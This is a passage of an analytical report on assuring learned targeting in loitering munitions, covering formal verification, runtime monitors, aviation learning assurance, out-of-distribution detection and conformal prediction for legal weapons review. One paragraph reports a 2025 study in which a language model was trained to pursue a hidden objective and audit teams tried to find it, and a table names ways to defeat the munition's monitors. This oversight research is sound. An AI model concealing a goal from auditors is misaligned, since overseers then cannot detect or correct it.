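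Formal verification can certify local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's output. This could be certified for each of 10,000 photographs of civilian vehicles, but the result would not cover a vehicle nobody photographed, or a photographed one in different light. Verification can also certify rules on measured quantities. The rule "never select an object shorter than four metres" would protect most small cars if length is measured reliably, but it would leave buses, tractors and ambulances unprotected.

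The most promising substitute is to let a second network define the set of inputs to verify. In one competition task, an image generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle ahead of a car. The verifier covers every picture the generator can produce when those inputs stay within given ranges. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 cases and found a violation in 12 of them. Another task used a network trained to imitate one real-world distortion of handwritten digits, and several tools solved it completely.

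This moves verification much closer to the conditions of use. However, the proof covers only the generator's pictures, so someone has to show that they include whatever the camera will see in the valley. If the generator never produces a school bus under camouflage netting, the proof does not cover that case. Engineers would have to compare the generator with the battlefield, as they did with the training images.

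Concept shift is another obstacle, and no image generator could remove it. The lorries the army sold to farmers look the same as the ones it kept, so no property of the image alone can distinguish them.

### Runtime monitors

When engineers can't prove that a learned component behaves well, they can sometimes stop its worst behaviour from taking effect. They add a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component, checked separately, that takes over when the learned one is about to take the vehicle outside set limits. They then prove that the monitor keeps the vehicle within those limits whatever the learned component commands.

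The model case is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented and fly into the ground. The system continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When waiting any longer would leave too little room to recover, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back. It has saved at least ten pilots. It works regardless of why the jet is diving, and would work equally well if a neural network were flying. However, it can't avoid a mast that is missing from the map.

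A similar monitor could keep the loitering munition inside its rectangle. If the munition flies at 50 metres a second and can bank at 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 255 metres. In the worst case, it is heading straight for the boundary with a 15-metre-a-second tailwind, and it will get about 390 metres closer to the boundary before the turn stops its approach. A one-second delay adds 65 metres and navigation error adds 20, so the monitor has to start the turn about 475 metres from the boundary.

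The munition then stays inside the rectangle whatever the policy outputs, as long as wind, delay and navigation error stay within those figures. With a margin of 475 metres on each side, the policy can fly without intervention in only about 73 per cent of the rectangle, although the camera can still view the rest. Corners need a little more room, because a turn away from one side may lead towards another. The monitor also has to reject any target outside the limits, because they apply to the final dive too.

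| Limit | What the monitor has to read | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | position, speed and wind | jammed or forged satellite signals |
| Time | a clock | a dive that has already begun |
| Number of engagements | a count of weapons released | several munitions with no link between them |

Each of these limits, like the enhanced safety rules tested on the X-62A, uses a quantity that a simple instrument can supply. Jamming is a serious problem for the area limit, but engineers can have the munition disarm itself once its estimated position error exceeds the margin. Munitions that can't communicate can't keep a common count of strikes, so a commander who wants no more than 20 strikes could limit the launch to 20 munitions, or launch 100 and divide the permission among them in advance.

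Together, the limits can cap the harm. If a monitor restricts a drone with four missiles to two engagements, no object in the area holds more than 40 people, and a missile harms only people at the object it hits, then at most 80 people can die, however badly the seeker performs. This cap may be far too high to justify the attack on its own. But a commander can know it before launch without understanding the policy, and it fits the demand that effects be "limited" better than any robustness certificate does.

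A monitor for civilian vehicles would have to recognize them at least as well as the seeker it was checking. A second learned model could still catch some errors, but it would also have a failure rate, so adding it would not prove that the system makes no such errors.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about a system's effects on the world, not just about parts of the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, a *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability.

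Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and under one proposal, AI systems that are as dangerous would have to meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate safety with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. Applied to weapons, this would suit the legal requirement of foreseeability quite well, because it concerns a system's effects and places the burden of proof on developers, who have the most time and information.

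Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate enough to extend strong guarantees to it. It is also hard to know the starting conditions in enough detail. Defenders can answer that a world model doesn't have to predict everything, and that modest models are already good enough for bridges and aircraft. A model can allow for a range of winds or human actions, and a proof that holds across the whole range is stronger than a prediction of any single one.

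Supporters and critics of formal verification are right about different properties of a munition. To prove that it stays inside a given rectangle, engineers need to model only air, gravity and navigation error, and they know how to bound all three. To prove that it causes no excessive civilian harm, they would also have to model what local farmers drive, where people shelter and how the enemy hides. If the model allows for anything, the proof fails, because the possible cases include one in which the munition strikes a tarpaulin with a family under it. A narrower model relies on the assumption that critics object to, and the enemy then has a reason to do whatever the model leaves out.

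Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Verifiers and the language for stating properties have both improved. A new version of the competition's standard format, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks at once. Tools also take less labour to build. Two developers built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it solved 3,108 cases with no incorrect results listed. This supports the view that AI will make formal methods take much less labour.

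Much less has changed for the other two components. The controllers in the two closed-loop tasks described above have at most six state variables. The drone task's properties were random variations on a single formula that people had chosen. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme, Safeguarded AI, to build the missing tools for describing real systems mathematically. Better tools may let engineers describe an electricity grid or a drone's flight in enough detail for a useful proof. For target selection, engineers lack information about particular people in a particular place, which a faster verifier doesn't supply.

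## Aviation learning assurance as a template for weapons

Tests and proofs each cover part of what a legal reviewer needs to know about a seeker. Civil aviation has long combined such evidence through *assurance*, a planned series of development steps, each documented so that a regulator can check it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are now extending assurance to components that learn from data, and a defence ministry could adopt the method.

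### Why the rules for flight software don't fit

Engineers assign an assurance level from A to E based on the worst effect a failure could have. Guidance for large airliners pairs each level with a target failure rate.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target, at most one in |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1,000,000,000 flight hours |
| B | Hazardous: a few people on board seriously or fatally injured | 10,000,000 flight hours |
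| C | Major: possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | 100,000 flight hours |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload | 1,000 flight hours |
| E | No effect on safety | no target |

The targets apply to whole systems. Engineers don't assign a failure rate to the software inside because no test campaign could demonstrate a rate as low as one in a billion. The assurance level determines how thoroughly they check the software under DO-178C, a standard that both agencies accept.

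DO-178C relies on tracing. The hand-written seeker from the first section, which looks for hot objects six to eight metres long, might have a requirement to reject anything longer than eight metres. A programmer writes a line of code to check the length, a tester tries an object of 8.1 metres, and the records link the requirement, the code and the test. A reviewer can start from the requirement and find the code, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. At levels A to C, testers also measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. A line that no test has run needs either another test or a reason for being there.

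A learned seeker has millions of parameters, and none of them implements a written requirement. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* concludes that for learned components the "links are broken" between requirements and implementation. Coverage also fails as a measure of testing. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which have to get such components approved.

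Developers can still apply DO-178C to the code that multiplies the parameters. This shows that the munition calculates the network's score correctly, but the network can still misclassify a tractor.

### EASA's process

EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*, which it set out in a 2024 concept paper. This is a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on.

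Developers first define the conditions of use, called the *operational domain* for the whole system and the *operational design domain* for the learned component. For a camera that guides a landing, the operational design domain might give ranges for height, visibility and runway width. These ranges determine which data the developers must collect.

Developers next set requirements for the data, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and check the actual datasets against them. They keep separate data for training, tuning and testing, and record every step from raw images to finished model. An auditor can use these records to find out how a particular version was produced and from what data, but not to trace individual parameters to requirements.

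Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA's process adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they install it on the aircraft's computer and verify the installed version. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, shows the W overlapping the ordinary V and the safety assessment, so developers still have to do all the conventional work.

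Verifying the trained model includes showing that it generalizes. EASA wants an upper bound on how much worse the model could perform on unseen data from its design domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. EASA concedes that it has no accepted methods yet for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

Developers usually train a model on large computers and run it on a small one, so they must show that moving the model has not degraded it. If the hardware later changes, they must work out which evidence they need to produce again.

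In service, the system records data that the developer uses to watch for problems and investigators can use after an accident. If the developer can't fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safeguards against the remaining risk.

### Where the documents stood in late 2026

EASA also classifies systems by the person's role. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it may act, but a person oversees and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, in some cases with nobody involved.

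The 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, covers the first two levels. EASA (2026) has since released a draft of Issue 03 for comment. A formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn the general approach into detailed specifications, which EASA links to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Separately, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, which they describe in a slide deck (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

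| Document | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 as guidance, not law | Reinforcement learning; Level 3; levels A and B; unsupervised learning above level D |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September | Systems that act without human oversight |
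| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue | Draft; EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2026 | All but supervised learning; models that change in service; levels A and B; information security; human factors |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 as a strategy, not a rule | No training method as such, but treats learning in service as a research topic |

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes the status of the rule proposal in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The joint standard is also late. Its committee, formed in 2019, received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot and was aiming for June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, along with a study of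 reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes. The function is assurance level D, because a pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules for this function, and recorded the agreement.

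These documents cover only part of the loitering munition. They were written for models like its seeker, which learned from labelled images and no longer changes. The flight policy was trained by reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 and the first issue of the joint standard both leave out. The munition as a whole belongs in Level 3 because nobody approves the strike.

### Taking the seeker through the process

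Suppose a ministry applies EASA's steps to the seeker anyway.

| Step | Could engineers produce the evidence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | Yes, but the answer is disputable | It depends on whose deaths the assessor counts |
| Conditions of use | Partly | They can list season, terrain, light and height, but not the enemy's next disguise |
| Data requirements and checks | Partly | They can count images for each listed condition, but not for features nobody listed |
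| Record of training | Yes | They control the whole process |
| Generalization | Partly | Tests can bound errors in the listed conditions, but not in a valley that differs from them |
| Installed model | Yes | They can run the same images on both computers |
| Monitoring in service | Mostly no | The munition destroys itself, and often nobody can check what it hit |

The first problem is that the seeker's assurance level depends on which harms the assessor counts. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems whose failure could make a small uncrewed aircraft lose control. An assessor who considers only the danger of the munition crashing could therefore choose level D. An assessor who counts the fourteen people killed at the field hospital would choose level A, for which neither EASA nor the draft standard yet accepts learned components.

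Checking the data is more productive. The 24 combinations of season, terrain and light from the testing example, multiplied by five kinds of object (armoured vehicles, lorries, tractors, buses and sheds), make 120 combinations. With 80,000 training images, the average is about 667 for each. By simply counting the images in each combination, the engineers would find that none show tractors in snow, and they could then photograph some.

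The count would reveal the seeker's reliance on churned earth only if someone had listed churned earth as a feature. Listing it doubles the combinations to 240. Ten more yes-or-no features, such as netting, smoke or a trailer, would raise the total to 245,760, about three times the number of images. Engineers can check completeness for a short list of features, but they have to choose the list. The missing generator is the same problem, because generators are not among the five kinds of object listed.

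The installed model is the easiest part, though a summary figure can mislead. Say the munition's chip stores each parameter less precisely than the training computer did. Engineers run 10,000 test images on both, and the decisions match on all but six, which is 99.94 per cent agreement. But if 5,000 of the images show other objects, the original seeker wrongly flagged about five of them. If all six changes are new false alarms, the total more than doubles, to about 11. A reviewer should ask which decisions changed as well as how many.

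The comparison with aviation is weakest on monitoring. An airliner lands several times a day with its recordings intact. A munition could transmit its last images, but not if it is jammed, and jamming is probably most common where the enemy is working hardest to deceive the seeker. The army would therefore collect a biased sample. Reconnaissance drones that carry the same seeker without a warhead, and return, would be a better source. Analysts could compare what the seeker would have attacked in an area with what was there, before anyone relied on it in that area.

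### What a legal reviewer would gain

The main benefit of learning assurance is a record that a lawyer can use. In the hospital example, it would have produced the list of tested object types that the commander needed. After an attack, investigators can also use the record to establish what the developers knew and when.

A second benefit comes from fixing the model before approval. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays the same in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assure a learned model before use, but nobody can qualify each version of a learning model, so its assurance has to cover the learning process. The FAA regards this problem as unsolved and suggests it may require new rules, such as recurrent certification.

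Testing every version of a weapon that keeps learning in service would quickly become impractical. If 100 reusable drones each updated their own seekers every night, the army would have 3,000 versions after 30 days. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate would take 299 missions without a failure for each version, or 897,000 missions in total. Perhaps an army could restrict the updates to a few harmless adjustments and prove something about their effects. Until it can, a lawyer reviewing a weapon whose target selection keeps changing has no fixed behaviour to assess.

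A developer can still improve a frozen model by collecting data in service, retraining it and releasing a new version, which goes through assurance before use. The FAA also treats a change in the surroundings as a safety matter when it goes beyond the conditions the developer first considered. Applying this approach to weapons would settle part of the argument over what counts as a "material change", since retraining and a move to a new climate would both count.

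The FAA also declines to treat AI as a person. It holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting the requirements, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. This approach fits the law of armed conflict, which places duties on people and states.

However, a developer can keep good records and still build a bad seeker. The FAA has a similar reservation about the joint standard, which it considers too focused on how developers work and not enough on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants direct evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A weapons reviewer has even more reason to insist on this evidence, because the legal question is what the weapon will do to people. Process records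 are useful mainly for judging whether the error figures can be trusted.

### What doesn't carry over

An airliner's design domain can describe fog because fog doesn't adapt when engineers learn to handle it. A seeker's design domain would have to include the assumption that the enemy hides vehicles as he did in the training data, and the enemy can change his methods overnight. Aviation does defend its computers against attackers, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on information security for AI. But hiding a tank under a farmer's tarpaulin isn't a computer intrusion, and software security wouldn't detect it.

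If an army retrains its seeker every two weeks to keep up with changing enemy disguises, it must either repeat the assurance process each time or fly with a model that no longer suits the battlefield. Automated checks would speed up counting the data and verifying the installed model. Collecting enough photographs of enemy vehicles in a new disguise takes longer, and the disguise may have changed again by the time the army has them. An outdated dataset can still pass every check if the requirements are also outdated.

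Secrecy removes some of the outside scrutiny that makes the civil system work. Thousands of engineers comment on aviation standards, a regulator outside the company examines the evidence, and investigators publish accident reports that competitors read. A defence ministry may commission, test, review and use a weapon while keeping the results classified throughout. A classified record can still be thorough, and a government lawyer with the right clearance can read it. But an ally that buys the munition has to carry out its own review and may never see the training data. Engineers at rival companies, who are among the people best placed to notice an omission, won't see the data either.

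Aviation and weapons differ more deeply in purpose. The committee's slides treat machine-learning safety as a matter of how well a model performs at a set threshold and which errors are acceptable. This works for runway detection, where better performance is nearly always safer. But a perfect detector of armoured vehicles would also detect every armoured ambulance and every tank whose crew is trying to surrender. It would meet its requirements, and the assurance process would record no error. Someone first has to write the legal protections for ambulances and surrendering crews into the requirements, and nobody has a good set of labelled images for testing whether a detector recognises surrender.

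Assurance is in one respect easier for a weapon than for an airliner. An autopilot has to keep the aircraft flying even when its model's output is uncertain, whereas a munition can abort its attack and come down in an empty field. Developers can program it to do this whenever a monitor detects that it has left its listed operating conditions. The safeguard fails only when the munition has left those conditions and the monitor doesn't detect it.

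### Whose tolerable risk?

Aviation's target failure rates don't transfer to weapons, whether for catastrophic failures or minor ones. In the first section's front-line example, about one detection in six was wrong. If every half-hour flight ends in an attack on the first detection, there is roughly one wrong strike in every three flight hours. That rate is about 350 million times the target for an airliner's catastrophic failures and about 350 times the target for minor ones. Most wrong strikes at the front might hit an empty shed, but even if only one in a hundred killed anyone, the gap would still be very large.

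No army would meet the safety target set for airliners, and the law doesn't require it to. But a munition shouldn't be given a lax target from another part of aviation just because it is small and uncrewed. The FAA describes a "safety continuum", the range of risk that society accepts, with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental aircraft and drones at the other. Unlike airline passengers, civilians near a military target don't choose the risk or benefit from it, and the society that would be accepting it on their behalf may be the one attacking them.

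The acceptable rate for a weapon also depends on where it is used. A rough calculation for a single attack would be

highest acceptable rate of wrong strikes = highest acceptable expected deaths / average deaths per wrong strike.

Suppose a commander judges that the military advantage would justify an expected 0.1 civilian deaths, and a wrong strike in the area would kill four civilians on average. The rate of wrong strikes must then stay below 2.5 per cent. If the only objects the seeker confuses with tanks are buses carrying 40 people, the limit is 0.25 per cent. Even when the rate is below the limit, the duty to take precautions requires her to reduce the harm further where feasible.

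A ministry that borrows from aviation should adopt its record-keeping, frozen models and change control, but not its tables of target failure rates. It could also keep the principle that more dangerous uses need stronger evidence, measuring danger by the risk to people near the target.

### Military adoption

EASA's process does not bind armed forces. EASA's basic regulation doesn't cover aircraft on military operations, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. But armed forces have borrowed from civil aviation before. European military airworthiness authorities use a common set of requirements modelled on EASA's, and the A400M military transport has an EASA type certificate.

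The new guidance could also reach defence ministries through institutional routes. In EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its outgoing president, Guillaume Roger, cites a partnership with the European Defence Agency and a technical cooperation agreement with NATO. These are agreements to cooperate on standards, and neither is a decision by a weapons authority to assess target selection this way.

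Even if an airworthiness authority adopted learning assurance for weapons, that would answer only part of the legal question. The authority considers whether an aircraft can fly safely, mainly for its crew and the people below. The officials who approve warheads and fuzes consider whether a munition explodes when it should. A munition that flies safely and detonates on time could satisfy both even if its learned seeker picks the wrong vehicle, so the ministry would have to make someone explicitly responsible for the evidence on what the seeker selects.

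## Which safety research would make weapons more predictable in law

A ministry official responsible for the evidence on what a learned seeker selects would find that some of that evidence doesn't exist, because nobody yet knows how to produce it. AI safety researchers are working on parts of this problem. For legal purposes, their work helps if it lets a reviewer or commander foresee a type, rate or instance of failure that they couldn't foresee before. Some good engineering doesn't do this.

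### Holding fire at the unfamiliar

One idea is to have the weapon detect when an image is unlike its training data, and abstain from striking. Engineers call the first step *out-of-distribution detection*. The detector scores how unfamiliar each image is, and if the score is above a set threshold, the munition breaks off and comes down in an empty field. With a good detector, the only loss in the case of the generator behind the hospital would have been one munition.

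Most detectors get that number from the classifier the engineers have trained. Some use its confidence, and treat an image as unfamiliar if no label gets a high probability. These would have missed the generator, because the classifier's confidence was 0.999. Others use *features*, the numbers a network computes just before its final decision, and measure how far they are from those of the training images. In the one-measurement seeker described earlier, the only feature is heat. The armoured vehicles clustered around 7 and the generator measured 12, so this kind of detector would have flagged it. But it would miss a field kitchen that measures 7, because the seeker measures nothing else that could distinguish the kitchen from an armoured vehicle.

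Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole approach of using a classifier's features to detect unfamiliar inputs is flawed, because a network trained to separate a few classes learns the features that separate them and nothing in its training makes it learn others. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then used a distance-based detector to pick out dogs. The probability that the detector ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random picture from the trained classes was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

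Larger networks had the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. It still couldn't separate them cleanly on the harder collections. Using only the most informative features raised the distance-based score by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at detecting others. Bigger models, groups of models and extra training on sample outliers didn't solve the problem either.

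Detecting unfamiliar objects also has theoretical limits. A detector trained only on familiar images learns the same rule whatever unfamiliar objects it later meets. Unless that rule rejects every image, it accepts some, and the unfamiliar objects may all be among those. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove several impossibility theorems, showing that in some settings no algorithm can be relied on to approach the best possible detector, however much data it has. They add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

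Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Roughly, the strict definition requires a single number of training images that is enough in every case, while the weaker one lets the number vary from case to case. This helps engineers more than it helps a reviewer, who can't tell whether a supplier has collected enough images if the answer depends on objects nobody has thought of.

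The detector can still improve a commander's forecast for tested kinds of object. In the earlier rectangle, 30 of the 2,000 other objects were generators, and she had to allow for 32 false detections. With a detector that catches nine in ten generators, she can allow for about five. The munition may also hold fire on untested kinds of object, but she can't count on that in her estimate before launch, so abstention does more to limit the weapon's effects than to help her predict them.

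### A guarantee of one per cent

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's scores into a rule with a stated error rate. The engineers take 499 labelled images that the seeker has not trained on, called calibration images. For each one they work out an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the seeker gave to the correct label. A tank that the seeker rated 0.97 likely to be armoured gets an error score of 0.03. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. For n images and a target error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

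k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With a target error rate of 1 per cent, the calculation is 500 × 0.99 = 495, so the threshold is the 495th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. For a new object, the seeker keeps every label with an error score of 0.8 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.2. If "armoured" gets 0.6 and "other" gets 0.4, the seeker keeps both labels and the munition holds fire. If "armoured" gets 0.95, the seeker keeps only that label and the munition attacks.

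The correct label will be among those kept at least 99 per cent of the time, provided the new image comes from the same process as the other 499. When all 500 error scores are sorted, the new image's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 500 places, and in 495 of them it doesn't exceed the threshold. This argument assumes nothing about how the network works, so it holds even for an opaque one. With 499 images, the lowest possible target error rate is 1 in 500, and a target of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 images.

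The 99 per cent is an average over conditions. If nine images in ten show summer and one in ten shows snow, the seeker could make no errors in summer and be wrong about one object in ten in snow. Engineers can calibrate separately for snow, or for buses, but they need a new set of images for each condition they list.

The 1 per cent error rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For the set they actually have, there is about a 44 per cent chance that the true error rate is above 1 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance that it is above 2 per cent. If they use the 498th smallest score as the threshold, the chance of exceeding 1 per cent drops to 4 per cent. A reviewer who expects the 95 per cent confidence usual in testing should ask for this stricter threshold, which makes the weapon hold fire more often.

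The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If snow pushes a fifth of the error scores above 0.8, the error rate rises to 20 per cent and the seeker keeps operating as before. The seeker also attacks the generator, because it gives "other" a probability of only 0.001 and so rules it out. Some methods adjust the threshold as conditions change, but they generally need to learn afterwards which answers were wrong, and a munition that is destroyed in its own attack can't send back that information.

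### Looking for the wrong cue

Seeker B passed its test because only ten of the test objects stood on churned earth. Interpretability tools might have exposed the fault without a bigger test. In the simplest method, engineers divide an image into 64 squares, cover them one at a time with plain grey, and record how far the score falls. If covering a tank's turret lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.95, but covering the mud beside it lowers the score to 0.30, the seeker may be relying on the mud. Engineers can check this by photographing tractors in mud and counting the seeker's mistakes.

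This method can reveal types of failure that nobody had anticipated, whereas most of the others start from a list of things that might go wrong. Once a type of failure is known, ordinary testing can measure how often it occurs.

Covering part of an image with a grey square to see what a model relies on can also mislead, because the altered image is itself unfamiliar, which may be why the score fell. Someone has to recognise the cue as a wrong one, which is easy with mud but hard with a faint texture left by one camera's lens. A search that finds no shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that even for object detection, explanations depend heavily on the model, the training data and the context, and often degrade when the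 data shift. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put real-world performance ahead of interpretability in any standard for AI weapons, because interpretability is poorly standardized for complex models.

The decision to approve a weapon shouldn't rest on a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most influenced a model's output. Testers can use much weaker tools to look for possible failures, since a false lead wastes only an afternoon of extra tests, such as photographing tractors.

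### Learning and checking objectives

For a flight policy, the hidden fault may be in the reward. Instead of writing the points themselves, engineers can show an officer two recorded flights and ask which is better, then fit a reward R to many such answers. A common formula is

chance that the officer prefers flight A to flight B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If officers choose a flight that returned without hitting a target over one that cut off a hospital's power in 19 out of 20 comparisons, the fitted reward for the first flight ends up about 2.9 points higher. Nobody has to think of the hospital in advance, because the officers only have to recognise the harm when they see it. Two earlier problems remain. The simulator has to include the power supply, and a policy trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal.

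Researchers have made some progress on checking the goal of a finished model. In 2025 a group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. The experiment involved only four teams and one language model, so it is weak evidence about flight policies, but a ministry that buys a sealed munition from abroad has about as much access as the fourth team.

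### Forecasting a condition before testing it

An ordinary test measures the error rate in conditions engineers have already sampled, while a *predictive evaluation* checks whether they can forecast it in new conditions.

The testing example has 24 combinations of season, terrain and light. Engineers can leave out one, perhaps winter forest at night, develop the seeker on the other 23, forecast its error rate in the missing one, and then test it there. Repeating this for each combination gives 24 forecasts to compare with 24 results. If the worst forecast is too low by a factor of three, the commander can use that factor as a safety margin in the valley, where nobody has tested the seeker. The counting argument from conformal prediction applies again if the valley is in effect one more draw from the same range of conditions. There is then roughly a 1 in 25 chance that the error rate in the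 valley is more than three times the forecast.

The one-in-25 figure is coarse, and it rests on an assumption that fails when an enemy chooses the conditions. The method also multiplies the amount of training and testing required. But it addresses the legal question she must answer, which is how the weapon will behave in *this* attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a similar proposal, calling for performance thresholds for changed contexts, stress tests, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. Lindelauf and Meerveld still list how well target-recognition models perform under data drift among the questions that militaries need to answer.

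### An order of usefulness

The table ranks the five directions by how directly they bear on the requirement to anticipate and limit effects.

| Research direction | Type | Rate | Instance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predictive evaluation | Some | Yes, including for untested conditions | No | An enemy who picks the conditions |
| 2. Interpretability for audit | Yes, including cues nobody listed | Only by guiding tests | No | Finding nothing proves little |
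| 3. Detection and abstention | No | For tested kinds of object | Sometimes, in flight | Misses objects that resemble targets |
| 4. Learning and checking objectives | Yes, mainly for flight policies | No | No | Depends on the simulator |
| 5. Conformal prediction | No | Yes, in familiar conditions | No | Lapses when conditions shift |

Conformal prediction ranks last, despite having the cleanest proof, because it reveals no failure that a held-out test would have missed. It lets the user choose an error rate, but a lower rate means missing more tanks. Someone who cares more about limiting effects than anticipating them could reasonably rank detection first, since it is the only one of the five that can stop a dive that has already begun.

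### Restricting the use instead

It is easier for a commander to restrict where, when and against what she uses the weapon. If she cuts the search time from thirty minutes to ten, the munition examines a third as many objects. In the front-line rectangle, the expected number of false detections falls from 2 to about 0.7. She can make this change in a minute, whereas engineers would have to cut the seeker's error rate by two thirds to achieve the same reduction. However, the shorter search also lowers the expected number of tanks detected from 9.5 to about 3.

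Restricting the area can reduce false detections with less loss of effectiveness. If 1,500 of the 2,000 other objects are in villages that cover a tenth of the rectangle, excluding the villages removes about three quarters of the false detections, and the weapon can still attack any tank in the open. Like the circle around the field hospital, the exclusion also protects the people inside it from unforeseen failures, and a runtime monitor can enforce it.

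However, a restriction chosen without knowing what the seeker responds to may miss the danger. Seeker B would still attack the tractors, because the churned earth is in the fields outside the villages. The enemy can also work out where the munition doesn't go and park there. An army can therefore combine the two courses, starting with narrow limits and using research to find out which ones it can safely relax. A ministry can then value a research project by the ground, hours and targets it would add to what a reviewer could approve.

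### Who should pay, and who should set the rules

Some want defence ministries to fund research on robustness, including tools like those Kuntz calls for to predict targeting errors. Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that companies' incentives favour speed and market share, and that companies often keep their methods secret. They conclude that armed forces need their own expertise and contracts that let trusted officials audit the systems they buy. They also warn against rushing for fear of falling behind rivals. Public funding also makes economic sense because no civilian customer needs a seeker that recognises camouflaged tanks in snow.

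The leaders of the Pentagon, titled the Department of War since September 2025, have put speed first. In the January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate in those 30 days would take about ten failure-free missions a day.

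The strategy has good reason to ask for feedback within days, because soldiers who use a system in the field every day find faults that no laboratory would. This approach suits software whose mistakes are frequent and do little harm better than it suits a seeker, whose wrong strikes may be rare and can each kill people.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include an instructor at the US Army War College, put rules first. They would give extra oversight to any system that needs machine learning to function and that contributes to decisions on lethal force, even if it only advises and a person approves. This would cover the loitering munition but not the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, which homes in on radars by simple rules. They propose that a voluntary group of states set and keep revising the validation standards, and that each government test its own weapons with its own staff.

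States might accept that because it protects their secrets, but each state would then be assessing its own weapons, as in legal review. The same paper warns that military funding of science can lead to secrecy, limits on publication and barriers to foreign colleagues. It recommends that institutions disclose such funding and keep students out of classified work unless they opt in. A ministry running a robustness programme could produce the error rates that lawyers need and then classify them.

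A third group fears that the research will make unlawful weapons look acceptable. They worry that researchers will give a reviewer under pressure who wants a number one that holds in stated conditions, and that the commander will get the number without the conditions. A weapon that should have failed its review would then be in service with a "99 per cent guarantee". Some opponents of these weapons also object on moral grounds that a machine shouldn't decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is, and better engineering can't answer that objection.

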